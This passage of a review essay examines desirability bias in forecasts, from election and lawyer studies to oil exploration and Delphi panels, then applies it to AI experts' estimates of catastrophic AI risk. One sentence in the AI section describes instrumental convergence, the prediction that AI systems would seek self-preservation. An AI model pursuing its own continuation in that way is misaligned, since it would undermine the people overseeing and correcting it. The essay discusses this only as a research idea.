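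Barnfield and Johns (2025), in *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future*, found no clear difference of this kind in Britain. In March 2023 they showed some of their 1,697 participants a real poll with a large Labour lead, then asked everyone to rate from 0 to 10 how likely each main party was to win a majority. The poll raised Labour's average rating by 0.36 and lowered the Conservatives' by 0.45, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two parties' supporters. But with average shifts this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

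Barnfield and Johns also measured hope, which psychologists define as a tendency to believe one can achieve one's goals. Among participants who had not seen the poll, Labour and Conservative supporters disagreed about the election only if they were fairly hopeful. The least hopeful supporters of both parties thought a Labour majority slightly more likely. If partisan newspapers alone caused the disagreement, it should not depend on hope, unless hopeful people read different newspapers. But few participants scored near the bottom of the hope scale, so the finding that the least hopeful supporters agreed depends heavily on the statistical model.

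### Imagining the other side's view

If people are too hopeful because they think mainly about their own side, considering the other side might help. *To hope was to expect* (Rose and Aspiras, 2020) tested this in three experiments, two on the 2016 US presidential election and one on a sports competition. Some participants imagined the view of a political rival or opposing fan just before making their forecasts. This weakened the link between what they wanted and what they expected, although in the sports experiment it did so only when participants gave an intuitive forecast before a more deliberate one.

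In *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election*, Smith, Windschitl and Crawley (2026) tried a similar exercise the day before Joe Biden defeated Trump. They analysed responses from 329 people who preferred one of the two candidates. One group imagined how someone with the opposite preference saw the election, another did the same and also guessed whom that person would expect to win, and a third did neither. All participants then predicted the winner, earning an extra dollar if they were right, and stated each candidate's probability of winning.

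About 82 percent of Trump supporters and 86 percent of Biden supporters predicted that their candidate would win. Preferences were almost as closely related to stated probabilities (r = 0.63) as to predictions (r = 0.69), though participants gave their probabilities after their predictions and may have made the two match. Neither exercise significantly weakened either relationship. Smith and colleagues calculated that any effect of the exercises was probably less than a third as large as the one Rose and Aspiras had found.

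The dollar that Smith and colleagues paid for accuracy may explain the different results. Rose and Aspiras did not pay for accuracy, so participants who had just imagined an opponent's view may have given answers they did not fully believe. Smith and colleagues could not test this explanation because they paid everyone. They also questioned people a day before the election, while Rose and Aspiras did so about a month before, when opinions may have been easier to change.

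Among participants who guessed the other side's forecast, 93 percent of Biden supporters said that a Trump supporter would expect Trump to win, and 74 percent of Trump supporters said that a Biden supporter would expect Biden to win. Knowing that other people's expectations follow their preferences did not noticeably change the participants' own expectations.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have failed because it gave people no new information. A Trump supporter who watches conservative news and talks mostly to other conservatives hears mainly reasons to expect a Trump win, and imagining a Biden supporter's view doesn't change what she has heard. Her expectation would reflect desirability bias if she chose the channel because she likes hearing that Trump is ahead, but not if she watches it because her family always has. Researchers could pay randomly chosen voters to follow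 the other side's news for a month. If the gap between the two sides' forecasts then shrank, that would show that their usual news had contributed to the disagreement, but not why they had chosen it.

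## Studies of professionals forecasting in their own field

Nearly all the experiments on desirability bias used students or people recruited online, many of whom had only just heard of the event they were forecasting. Professionals know far more about the events they forecast and often find out whether they were right, so they might learn to keep their hopes out of their estimates. But their income and reputation may depend on the outcome, and their knowledge gives them more ways to justify the answer they want. The few studies of professionals found large errors but usually could not show that desire had caused them.

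### Investors who choose their own stakes

Olsen (1997), in *Desirability Bias Among Professional Investment Managers*, reported that practising managers in the United States and Taiwan overpredicted outcomes they wanted and underpredicted outcomes they didn't want. At the time, there was very little evidence on whether experts had this bias, and finance academics had long claimed that financial markets were unusually free of bias.

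This pattern is hard to interpret among investors, because in their ordinary work they choose their own stakes. A manager who expects the price of oil to rise may buy shares in oil companies, and will then want the price to rise. Her preference matches her expectation because the expectation led her to buy the shares.

Selection can make an investment manager look too hopeful even when desire plays no part in her estimates. Suppose she assesses 100 companies that each have a 50 percent chance of a good year. She makes honest mistakes, putting half of them at 60 percent and half at 40, and buys shares in the companies she put at 60. Her estimates are now 10 points too high for the companies she wants to succeed and 10 points too low for the others.

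### Lawyers' forecasts of their own cases

In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked US lawyers about cases they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. Each lawyer named the minimum outcome she would count as a win, then estimated her probability of achieving at least that. The researchers later compared these estimates with the results of 481 cases. The lawyers had put their chances at 64.3 percent on average, but 56.8 percent of them reached their goals, a difference of 7.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 4 points.

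| Side the lawyer represented | Cases | Average stated probability | Reached the goal | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65.1% | 51.6% | 13.5 |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65.1% | 62.6% | 2.5 |
| Criminal prosecution | 79 | 72.8% | 67.1% | 5.7 |
| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50.1% | 43.7% | 6.4 |

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs were the most overconfident. Many work for a contingent fee, paid only if the client wins, so they have an especially strong reason to want a win. But the fee also gives them a reason to accept only cases that look strong, and like the investment manager, they will tend to accept the ones they have overrated. The 11-point difference between them and civil defendants' lawyers is also uncertain, since its margin of error is almost as large as the difference itself.

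Unlike people who predict cards, lawyers partly control the outcome, so some may have overrated their own skill rather than engaged in wishful thinking. A lawyer and her client can also change their goal. About 59 percent of the cases were settled out of court, and if a client accepted less than the original minimum to avoid the cost of a trial, the researchers would have counted the lawyer as having missed her goal.

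The 65 lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45 percent or less were too pessimistic. Their estimates averaged 27 percent, but 48 percent of them reached their goals. Lawyers who put their chances above 65 percent were too confident. Random errors would produce this pattern, because the highest estimates in any group tend to be too high and the lowest too low. The average gap of 7.5 points is therefore a better measure of the lawyers' optimism than the larger gap among the most confident.

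Lawyers with more than ten years in practice overestimated their success by about 8 points, and so did those with less experience. But Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues cite an earlier Dutch study in which specialists were better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to their actual success rates. Handling many similar cases may improve a lawyer's estimates more than years in practice do.

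Lawyers may learn little from long careers because they misjudge how well they have done. After the cases ended, the researchers asked the lawyers whether they had reached their minimum goals, without reminding them what those goals were, and about 66 percent said they had. A lawyer who believes she succeeds 66 percent of the time will see nothing wrong with forecasts that average 64 percent. Football fans also stayed too hopeful all season, even though they would have known whether their team had won.

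The researchers randomly assigned some lawyers to list reasons why they might fail before estimating their chances. The average estimate was 64.3 percent both with and without this exercise, and 18 lawyers would not name any reasons. Given the margin of error, the exercise could still have lowered estimates by nearly 4 points, about half the average overconfidence. A similar exercise reduced bias in earlier experiments by Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, but their participants judged simulated cases that the experimenters had assigned. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that lawyers may resist the exercise more when they are invested in a real case.

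Lawyers may also have professional reasons to sound confident, since a lawyer who voices doubts about her case may lose the client. The researchers let lawyers refer to their cases by code names, so exaggerating would not have helped them professionally. But a lawyer who has spent years reassuring clients may exaggerate out of habit or have come to believe her own reassurances.

### Oil wells

Geologists can't affect whether there is oil in the ground, so studies of oil exploration largely avoid the problem of forecasters influencing the outcome. *Forecasting Abilities of Individual Petroleum Explorers* (Milkov, 2020) surveyed 104 petroleum explorers, most of whom had more than 16 years of experience, about eleven wells. They estimated each well's probability of success and answered yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about the results. Their answers to those questions were on average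 only slightly better than random guesses.

Explorers who had identified a prospect themselves, or had evaluated a company's confidential data about it, made worse forecasts on average than those who had only the limited public information in the survey. They may have grown attached to their own prospects. But worse forecasts aren't necessarily more optimistic, and with so few wells, one or two surprises could have produced the difference. Milkov called many of the results preliminary.

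Park and colleagues noted that many of these experts predicted success for wells they had given less than a 30 percent chance. This, too, could happen without desire influencing the predictions. An explorer who thinks that three in ten wells of a certain kind find oil may predict success for three out of every ten. She may also predict success because she thinks a well is worth drilling, since one large discovery can pay for several dry wells.

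The stated probabilities could also have been too low. *Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes in Mexico in 2018–2022* (Milkov 2022) compared companies' estimates with the results of 80 exploration wells. The companies had given these wells an average chance of success of 35 percent, but 58 percent found oil or gas. Among the 46 wells with estimates below 35 percent, the average estimate was 25 percent and the success rate was 46 percent. Predicting success for all 46 would have contradicted the companies' estimates but been right almost half the time.

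The companies surely wanted to find oil, so desire should have raised their estimates of both their chances of finding it and how much they would find. They did somewhat overestimate the amount, as the typical discovery held about 76 percent of the volume they had expected, but they underestimated their chances by 23 percentage points.

The way companies chose which prospects to drill could explain the overestimates of volume. The offshore prospects they drilled had an average expected volume of 234 million barrels of oil equivalent, compared with 186 million for all the offshore prospects they had assessed. By favouring prospects that looked large, they would have drilled more of those whose size they had overestimated. They hardly selected by probability, since their estimates averaged 34 percent for the wells they drilled and 33 percent for all prospects.

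The low probabilities are harder to explain. Milkov counted a well as a success if it found any oil or gas that could flow, but some companies only count discoveries above a minimum size. That stricter definition would lower any estimates based on it. Explorers may also expect more blame for a dry well they called promising than for a discovery they called unlikely, which would give them a reason to state low figures. The companies could still have had a desirability bias, since without it their estimates might have been lower still. But wanting an outcome doesn't guarantee that professionals will overestimate its chances.

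### Expert panels on the future

Governments and companies often consult experts about developments that are years away. In the Delphi method, a common technique, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers, and can then revise their own over several rounds. In some Delphi studies, experts rate how desirable each scenario is as well as how probable, so researchers can compare the two.

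Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues (2022), in *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, asked 460 experts to assess 35 scenarios. The experts expected welcome changes in technology, leadership and the balance between work and private life, including more flexibility for employees. They also expected that teams would find it harder to stay close, so they did not simply forecast what they wanted.

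Experts who rate desirable scenarios as more probable may not be biased, because such scenarios may really be more likely. For example, if employees want flexible hours, employers have a reason to offer them. Experts who manage staff can also introduce the arrangements they favour.

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies. Experts gave higher probabilities to desirable scenarios, and lower ones to undesirable scenarios, than to scenarios they felt neutral about. The differences shrank over successive rounds but did not always disappear.

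The difference between experts who want an outcome and those who don't care can shrink without the panel's forecast improving. Suppose the true chance of a scenario is 50 percent. Three quarters of the panel want it to happen and put its chance at 70 percent, while the rest don't care and put it at 50, so the average is 65 percent. If the experts see this average and all move halfway towards it, their estimates become 67.5 and 57.5 percent. The gap has halved, but the average is still 65 percent, and the experts who were right have become less accurate. *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies* lists a bandwagon effect among the biases that can arise when panellists revise their answers.

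An expert's mood or temperament could also link her ratings of desirability and likelihood. The Delphi study *The impact of COVID-19 on the European football ecosystem* reports that participants' sentiments affected their ratings, and treats optimism and emotional wellbeing as possible signs of those sentiments. A cheerful expert might rate most scenarios as both more desirable and more likely than a gloomy colleague would. Researchers could remove this difference by comparing each expert's answers only with her own answers about other scenarios, but her preferences might still reflect what she knows about each scenario.

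### Correcting a panel's estimates

Ecken and colleagues proposed a procedure for estimating, after a Delphi study has ended, how much the bias has affected its results. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, a practical guide to the method, describes it as an adjustment of the panel's probabilities based on the experts' desirability ratings. A simple formula illustrates the principle:

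adjusted probability = stated probability − b × (desirability − 3)

Here experts rate desirability from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral, and stated probabilities rise by b percentage points with each extra point of desirability. If b is 4, an expert who rates a scenario 5 and gives it a 70 percent chance has an adjusted estimate of 62 percent (70 − 4 × 2). One who rates it 1 and gives it a 50 percent chance has an adjusted estimate of 58 percent (50 + 4 × 2). The correction reduces their disagreement from 20 percentage points to 4.

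This calculation assumes that desire caused the whole link between the ratings. Suppose an expert reads new evidence that a type of reactor is cheap to build, and therefore both wants and expects more of them. The formula would remove part of what she learned. It would make a similar mistake if she liked the reactors because she thought they were inevitable.

The formula also assumes that experts who feel neutral are unbiased, and that each point of desirability shifts every expert's estimate by the same amount. These assumptions are especially hard to check when the whole panel wants the same outcome. With nobody neutral or opposed, researchers have to estimate b from other scenarios, where desire may have had a weaker or stronger effect. Yet shared desires led Ecken and colleagues to worry about decisions based on Delphi results, because a shared bias does not cancel out in the average.

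Ecken and colleagues intended their procedure to complement the usual results rather than replace them. If a decision would be the same with the original and the adjusted probabilities, the size of the bias may not matter much. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* recommends quicker alternatives, such as calculating simple correlations or statistically removing the part of the probability ratings that desirability predicts. These can't show what caused the link between desirability and probability ratings either.

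### Whether findings about students apply to experts

Experiments with students found the most bias when the evidence was balanced or ambiguous. If the same is true of experts, expertise should reduce the bias to the extent that it makes the evidence clearer. It may not make the evidence clear on every question. The explorers in Milkov's survey gave widely differing probabilities for the same well despite their training.

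Feedback differs between professions too. A weather forecaster soon learns whether it rained, cannot influence the weather, and usually has little reason to care about the result. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues point out that lawyers can influence their cases and care much more about how they end. They also cite research in which experts' predictions depended on whom they worked for, and experts committed to an outcome were more often overconfident. But if experts choose their clients, these differences could again reflect what they already believed.

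Randomly assigning stakes would address this problem, but the lawyers, oil explorers and Delphi panellists all had stakes that came from their own careers. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues randomly assigned only the exercise of listing reasons.

An experimenter could ask petroleum geologists to estimate the probability that wells in an unfamiliar region will find oil. A randomly chosen half of the geologists would be paid if a well succeeded, and the other half if it failed. All of them would also earn money for accuracy. A difference between the two groups' estimates would show the effect of having a stake in the outcome. Repeating the experiment with students, using the same wells and data, would show whether expertise reduces that effect. The experiment could not reproduce the stake of a geologist who has spent twenty years arguing that a region contains oil.

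## What the evidence implies for experts' estimates of AI risk

Like the lawyers and oil explorers, AI experts have stakes that come from their own careers. Some own shares in companies that build AI systems, some depend on grants to study the dangers, and many have defended a position in public for years. But nobody can compare their estimates with a success rate, as Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did with lawyers' forecasts, because an AI catastrophe has never happened. We therefore have only indirect evidence, from surveys that show which experts give which estimates and from experiments on other people whose task partly resembled the experts' task.

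### What experts currently estimate

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey that began in 2016. The respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They answered in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 percent. The mean was 18.3 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. Across three versions of the question, 26 percent of researchers put the chance at 25 percent or more. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresented employees of the companies with the most advanced systems.

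The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks a standing panel of AI experts more specific questions. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

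A third group of experts considered a much smaller catastrophe over a much shorter period. MIT Sloan (2026) announced a study of 272 experts from industry, academia, government and civil society. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that they saw a 10 percent chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years.

Some current and former employees of AI companies have also given public estimates. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and its competitor OpenAI of gambling with humanity's future. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. In interviews with the nonprofit Palisade Research, Neel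 Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about half. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article about the interviews, notes that Palisade does not consider its sample representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and many came from safety teams.

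All these figures concern future systems. Developers can rate their existing models very differently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Hubinger as saying "the risk from present models is low", although he put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. A company has a direct stake in the rating of its own model, because finding the model dangerous could delay its release. But it also has test results that outsiders lack, so a lower rating than outsiders expected would not prove bias.

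Comparing the estimates is risky because they concern different events, periods and conditions. Wording can matter greatly even when two questions seem to have the same subject. In the AI Impacts survey, as Portfolio reports, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. Answers to the questions about extinction varied less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that respondents receive different versions at random, and in 2023 the median for each of the three versions was 5 or 10 percent. Still, a researcher who compared industry's answers to one version with academics' answers to another could find a twofold difference that had nothing to do with employers.

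### Differences between employers and fields

If working for an AI company made people underestimate the dangers, researchers in industry should worry less than academics. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and compared three groups. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

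| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but less inclined to agree with the other three statements. That isn't the pattern one would expect if their jobs had made them complacent. The groups were also very small, probably 14 people in industry and 7 safety researchers, since every industry average is a multiple of 1/14 and every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7. The 0.30 difference between industry and academics on the first statement is well within the margin of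 error.

The safety researchers clearly differed from everyone else. Their work gives them a motive to think the risk is serious, since few people would fund research on a danger that didn't exist. But most of them had attended the same AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, and people who apply for one are usually worried already.

Field also found that people's preferences were linked to their expectations. People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (an average of 3.4), while people who never wanted it tended to disagree (1.8). The more obvious explanation is that people who think they can turn AI off have less reason to delay it. Wishful thinking could also produce this link, if people who are eager for AGI persuade themselves that it is safe.

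The least concerned participants also knew the least about ideas from safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would seek things like self-preservation. They may have been unconcerned because they had never encountered the arguments, or they may never have looked for the arguments because the subject seemed far-fetched to them.

For a later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Desire and honest differences in assumptions can both influence a forecast most where evidence is lacking.

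The people surveyed in Field's studies and by AI Impacts and FRI already had their jobs and opinions, so the results can't show whether having a stake shifts a person's estimate.

### How hiring can look like bias

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, of whom 50 put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent and 50 put it at 30 percent. A laboratory hires 40 of the first group and only 10 of the second, because people who consider the work dangerous seldom apply. The average estimate is 7.6 percent inside the laboratory ((40 × 2 + 10 × 30) / 50) and 24.4 percent outside it ((10 × 2 + 40 × 30) / 50), even though no one has changed their mind since joining.

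Because this gap comes from selection, the right response is to survey the whole field, whose average estimate is 16 percent. Treating the gap as bias and adding 16.8 points to every employee's estimate would turn 2 percent into 18.8 percent for an employee who had held her estimate since long before the laboratory hired her.

Through resignations, too, an AI company could lose some of its most worried employees, while others stay because they are worried. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee, said he had left because AI development needs real government oversight. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks.

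A self-selected group can differ a great deal from other people even without a common employer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, they put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers had given an average of 16.2 percent to a similar question in 2023. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap. The paper also mentions differences in wording and answer format, and the progress of AI in the two years between the surveys.

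### How the experts' task compares with the experiments

Most surveys of AI risk ask for a number, and they ask how likely something is. Both features suggest that desirability bias shifts the answers only slightly. But the effect on such answers was close to zero mainly where people could copy or calculate them, and an AI expert can't calculate the risk the way she could calculate the odds of drawing a particular card. She may know that several prominent colleagues have said 10 percent, and repeat that. Copying would keep her own wishes out of her answer, but it would also pass on any bias in the copied figure.

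The evidence about AI is ambiguous, and in experiments that varied ambiguity, the bias was usually larger when the evidence was less clear. Experts have to weigh arguments about future systems against tests of existing ones. They disagree widely even about questions with a definite answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent, and another quarter at 30 percent.

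Experts also get very little feedback on their long-term estimates. Suppose one expert gives a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10 percent. If none occurs, that result favours the first expert by a factor of only 1.06 (95/90). If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, arguing that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that warnings of extinction are not.

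Researchers can check forecasts of nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, nuclear war and other dangers. On 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, experts in these subjects were about as accurate as superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The experts' stakes evidently did not make them much worse forecasters overall, but greater knowledge may have offset greater bias. Accuracy over three years is also weak evidence of which group to trust about 2100.

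That distance in time is another reason to suspect a larger shift, since people seem to become less hopeful only when a result is near.

The experts' stakes also differ in kind from those in the experiments. An AI catastrophe would be terrible for nearly everyone. If wanting to survive makes a catastrophe seem less likely, it should lower everybody's estimate, and comparing experts with different employers would not reveal the error. The experts' stakes differ mostly in what they would gain or lose from other people's beliefs about AI. An AI company employee's shares may lose value if regulators decide that AI is dangerous, and a safety researcher may lose her grant if funders decide that it isn't. The experiments on cards, games and races hardly addressed this kind of interest. The lawyers who had spent years reassuring clients are a closer comparison.

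Experts do have opposing stakes in the events that some AI questions ask about. In its 2026 survey, FRI asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that one of them would do so by 2030. An employee with shares in an AI company may hope this never happens, while a campaigner for regulation hopes it will. The experimental findings apply more directly to questions like this one than to questions about extinction.

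They also apply more directly to flat predictions than to probabilities. A researcher who says "we will solve this in time" deserves more suspicion than one who puts the chance at 80 percent. Like the students in Park and colleagues' experiments, she may be expressing loyalty to her own side. A pessimist who declares that everyone will die deserves the same suspicion, since he may have spent years committed to that view. Asking either of them for a probability won't remove every bias, but it will show how much doubt they left out of the prediction.

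### How large a shift might be

The pooled effect of desire on likelihood judgments about contests and similar events was g = 0.20. For applying this to AI risk, log-odds work better than percentage points, because a shift of three points would be trivial for an expert who says 50 percent and enormous for one who says 0.1 percent. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't.

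Suppose experts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5. This is plausible, since the answers to the AI Impacts survey would imply about 1.7 if the log-odds were normally distributed. A shift of g = 0.20 would then change the log-odds by 0.3 (0.20 × 1.5), which multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.35 (e^0.3). An estimate of 5 percent would rise to about 6.6 percent or fall to about 3.8 percent.

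Compared with the estimate of someone who has no stake, the shift would be about half as large, from 5 percent to 5.8 or 4.3 percent. But 0.20 may be too low, since the studies behind it average 0.52 when weighted equally. A shift of that size would move 5 percent to about 10 or 2.4 percent. None of those studies concerned AI, experts or events decades away, so the calculation gives a rough idea of the bias's size but can't be used to correct experts' estimates.

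Even the larger shift, 0.3 in log-odds, is much smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant subjects, gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 percent. These estimates differ by 5.3 in log-odds, about 18 times the larger shift. If desire affects AI experts roughly as much as it affected participants in the experiments, something else must explain most of this disagreement.

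### Which way the estimates would move

Owning shares in an AI company could bias an employee's estimate of the risk in either direction. She seems to have a reason to play down the risk, because alarming estimates could lead to laws that reduce the shares' value. But the shares will be worth most if AI becomes extremely powerful, and people who expect that tend to expect more danger as well. Suppose she accepts the FRI panel's median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, which are 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and considers no other possibilities. If wishful thinking about the company raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 30 to 60 percent, her overall estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises from 4.4 to 6.8 percent.

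This also complicates a warning in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such researchers might give high estimates of the risk because they expect AI to succeed.

Research funding also has mixed effects. A safety researcher's work is worth funding only if the danger is serious and research can reduce it, so she has a motive to believe both. The first belief raises her estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and the second lowers it.

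Concern for reputation can bias an estimate in either direction, depending on what the person has already said. It would be embarrassing to conclude that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand after warning of it for ten years, or that it is one in five after mocking the warnings. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that people should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her, but that does not settle whether they should think her estimate too high or too low.

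Many critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Coxon denied this when he resigned, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers use moderate language with the press but express fear in private. If he is right, their public statements understate how dangerous they believe AI is, which would be misreporting rather than desirability bias.

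Fear could raise or lower an estimate, as the shock and orchard experiments suggest. An expert who wants governments to act may also give a high figure as a precaution.

The events of 2026 show that a person's employer is a poor predictor of what she will say. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that Altman had also told his staff he was open to slowing OpenAI's own work. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* describes *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with more than 1,250 signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that the world may need to buy time but lacks the means to slow the whole industry.

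Slower development would probably cost many of these people money, so a simple wish for higher share prices does not easily explain their statements. But a slowdown that bound every company might protect the ones already in the lead. Smartmania reports that Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own. One therefore cannot tell from a call for restraint which belief about the risk would suit the speaker best.

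### Whether to discount an expert's estimate

There are good reasons to suspect that desirability bias affects experts' estimates of AI risk. The questions they answer require judgment, and experiments have found shifts in stated probabilities on questions of that kind. Experts have also had years to grow attached to their views, and they will face no consequences for a wrong answer for decades. The lawyers' forecasts suggest that long experience may not remove the bias.

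Yet it remains a conjecture that desirability bias shifts AI experts' estimates. The average effect on stated probabilities in experiments was small, and selection of people into groups would produce the same differences between those groups. In Field's survey, people in industry did not consistently worry less than academics. Among other professionals, the oil companies even erred in the direction opposite to their hopes.

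The evidence justifies checking whether desirability bias has shifted experts' estimates, but it doesn't justify discounting a particular expert's number by a fixed amount. Suppose an employee of an AI company puts the risk at 10 percent. If her stake in the company lowered her estimate by 0.3 in log-odds, she would otherwise have said 13 percent. If it raised her estimate by that much, she would otherwise have said 7.6 percent. Readers who don't know which happened have no reason to adjust her estimate up or down, but they should treat it as less precise. If they discount only the experts they disagree with, they add their own desirability bias to the experts'.

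The reader can instead ask what evidence the employee's estimate is based on, and whether people with a different stake accept it. If she relies on test results that only her company has seen, an outside evaluator could check them. Survey organisers can do more because they choose whom to ask. Averaging a panel's estimates doesn't remove a bias that its members share, so organisers should recruit people with opposing stakes and people with none, and record each person's employer, shareholdings and funding sources.

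### Tests that could separate desire from selection

The most natural test is to survey the same experts before and after they change employers. If laboratories simply hire people who are less worried, new employees' estimates should have been low before they joined and should stay about the same. If having a stake shifts estimates, their estimates should change after they join. Researchers would compare them with experts who didn't change jobs, since news about AI can change everyone's estimates at once.

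People also change jobs because they have changed their minds. Coxon's estimate may have been rising for months before he left Anthropic. With only one survey before a resignation and one after, such a rise could look like an effect of leaving, so researchers would need several surveys before the resignation to see when the change began.

A new employee's estimate may also change because of what she learns at the company. She may lower it after seeing that the company's safety measures work, or raise it after seeing that they don't. This gap in information between employees and outsiders may grow, since 17 of the 25 researchers in Field's interviews expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems most capable of coding and research for internal use. To reduce this problem, researchers could also ask about matters on which the company has no private information, such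 as whether a foreign parliament will pass a particular law on AI.

Following individuals would also require far fewer people. Researchers would need about 390 people in each of two separate groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of g = 0.20. If each person's log-odds changed between surveys by a standard deviation of 1 for unrelated reasons, about 90 people who changed jobs would be enough to detect a shift of 0.3, provided that many more stayed in their jobs as a comparison.

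When employees sell shares in their company, their financial stake can change while their job and information stay the same, so researchers could ask them for estimates shortly before and after they sell. Employees often cannot sell until a date the company set long in advance, so the date's arrival brings no news about AI. However, people choose how much to sell, and those who have become pessimistic about the company may sell more. Comparing all employees before and after the date, whether or not they sold, would avoid that problem but would show a smaller effect.

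Funders could go further and assign a stake at random. A foundation with more good proposals than it can fund could choose among them by lottery, then ask all the applicants for their estimates a year later. The winners and losers would have held similar views on average before the draw. But the winners would also have spent the year studying the subject, so a later difference between the groups could come from what the winners had learned rather than from their stake. Paying some of the losers to do comparable reading would help separate the two effects.

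A quicker experiment would use an event only months away, such as whether a new model will pass a certain test. Researchers would randomly assign AI experts stakes in the result, as in the experiment proposed for geologists. Some experts would predict the result and others would state a probability. Comparing the two groups would show whether the form of the answer matters as much for experts as it did for students.

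None of these designs would show whether experts say in public what they believe. To test that, researchers could randomly assign experts to give either estimates published under their names or estimates that nobody could trace to them. Lower estimates from the named group would support Coxon's complaint about executives, while higher ones would support the suspicion that companies exaggerate the danger.
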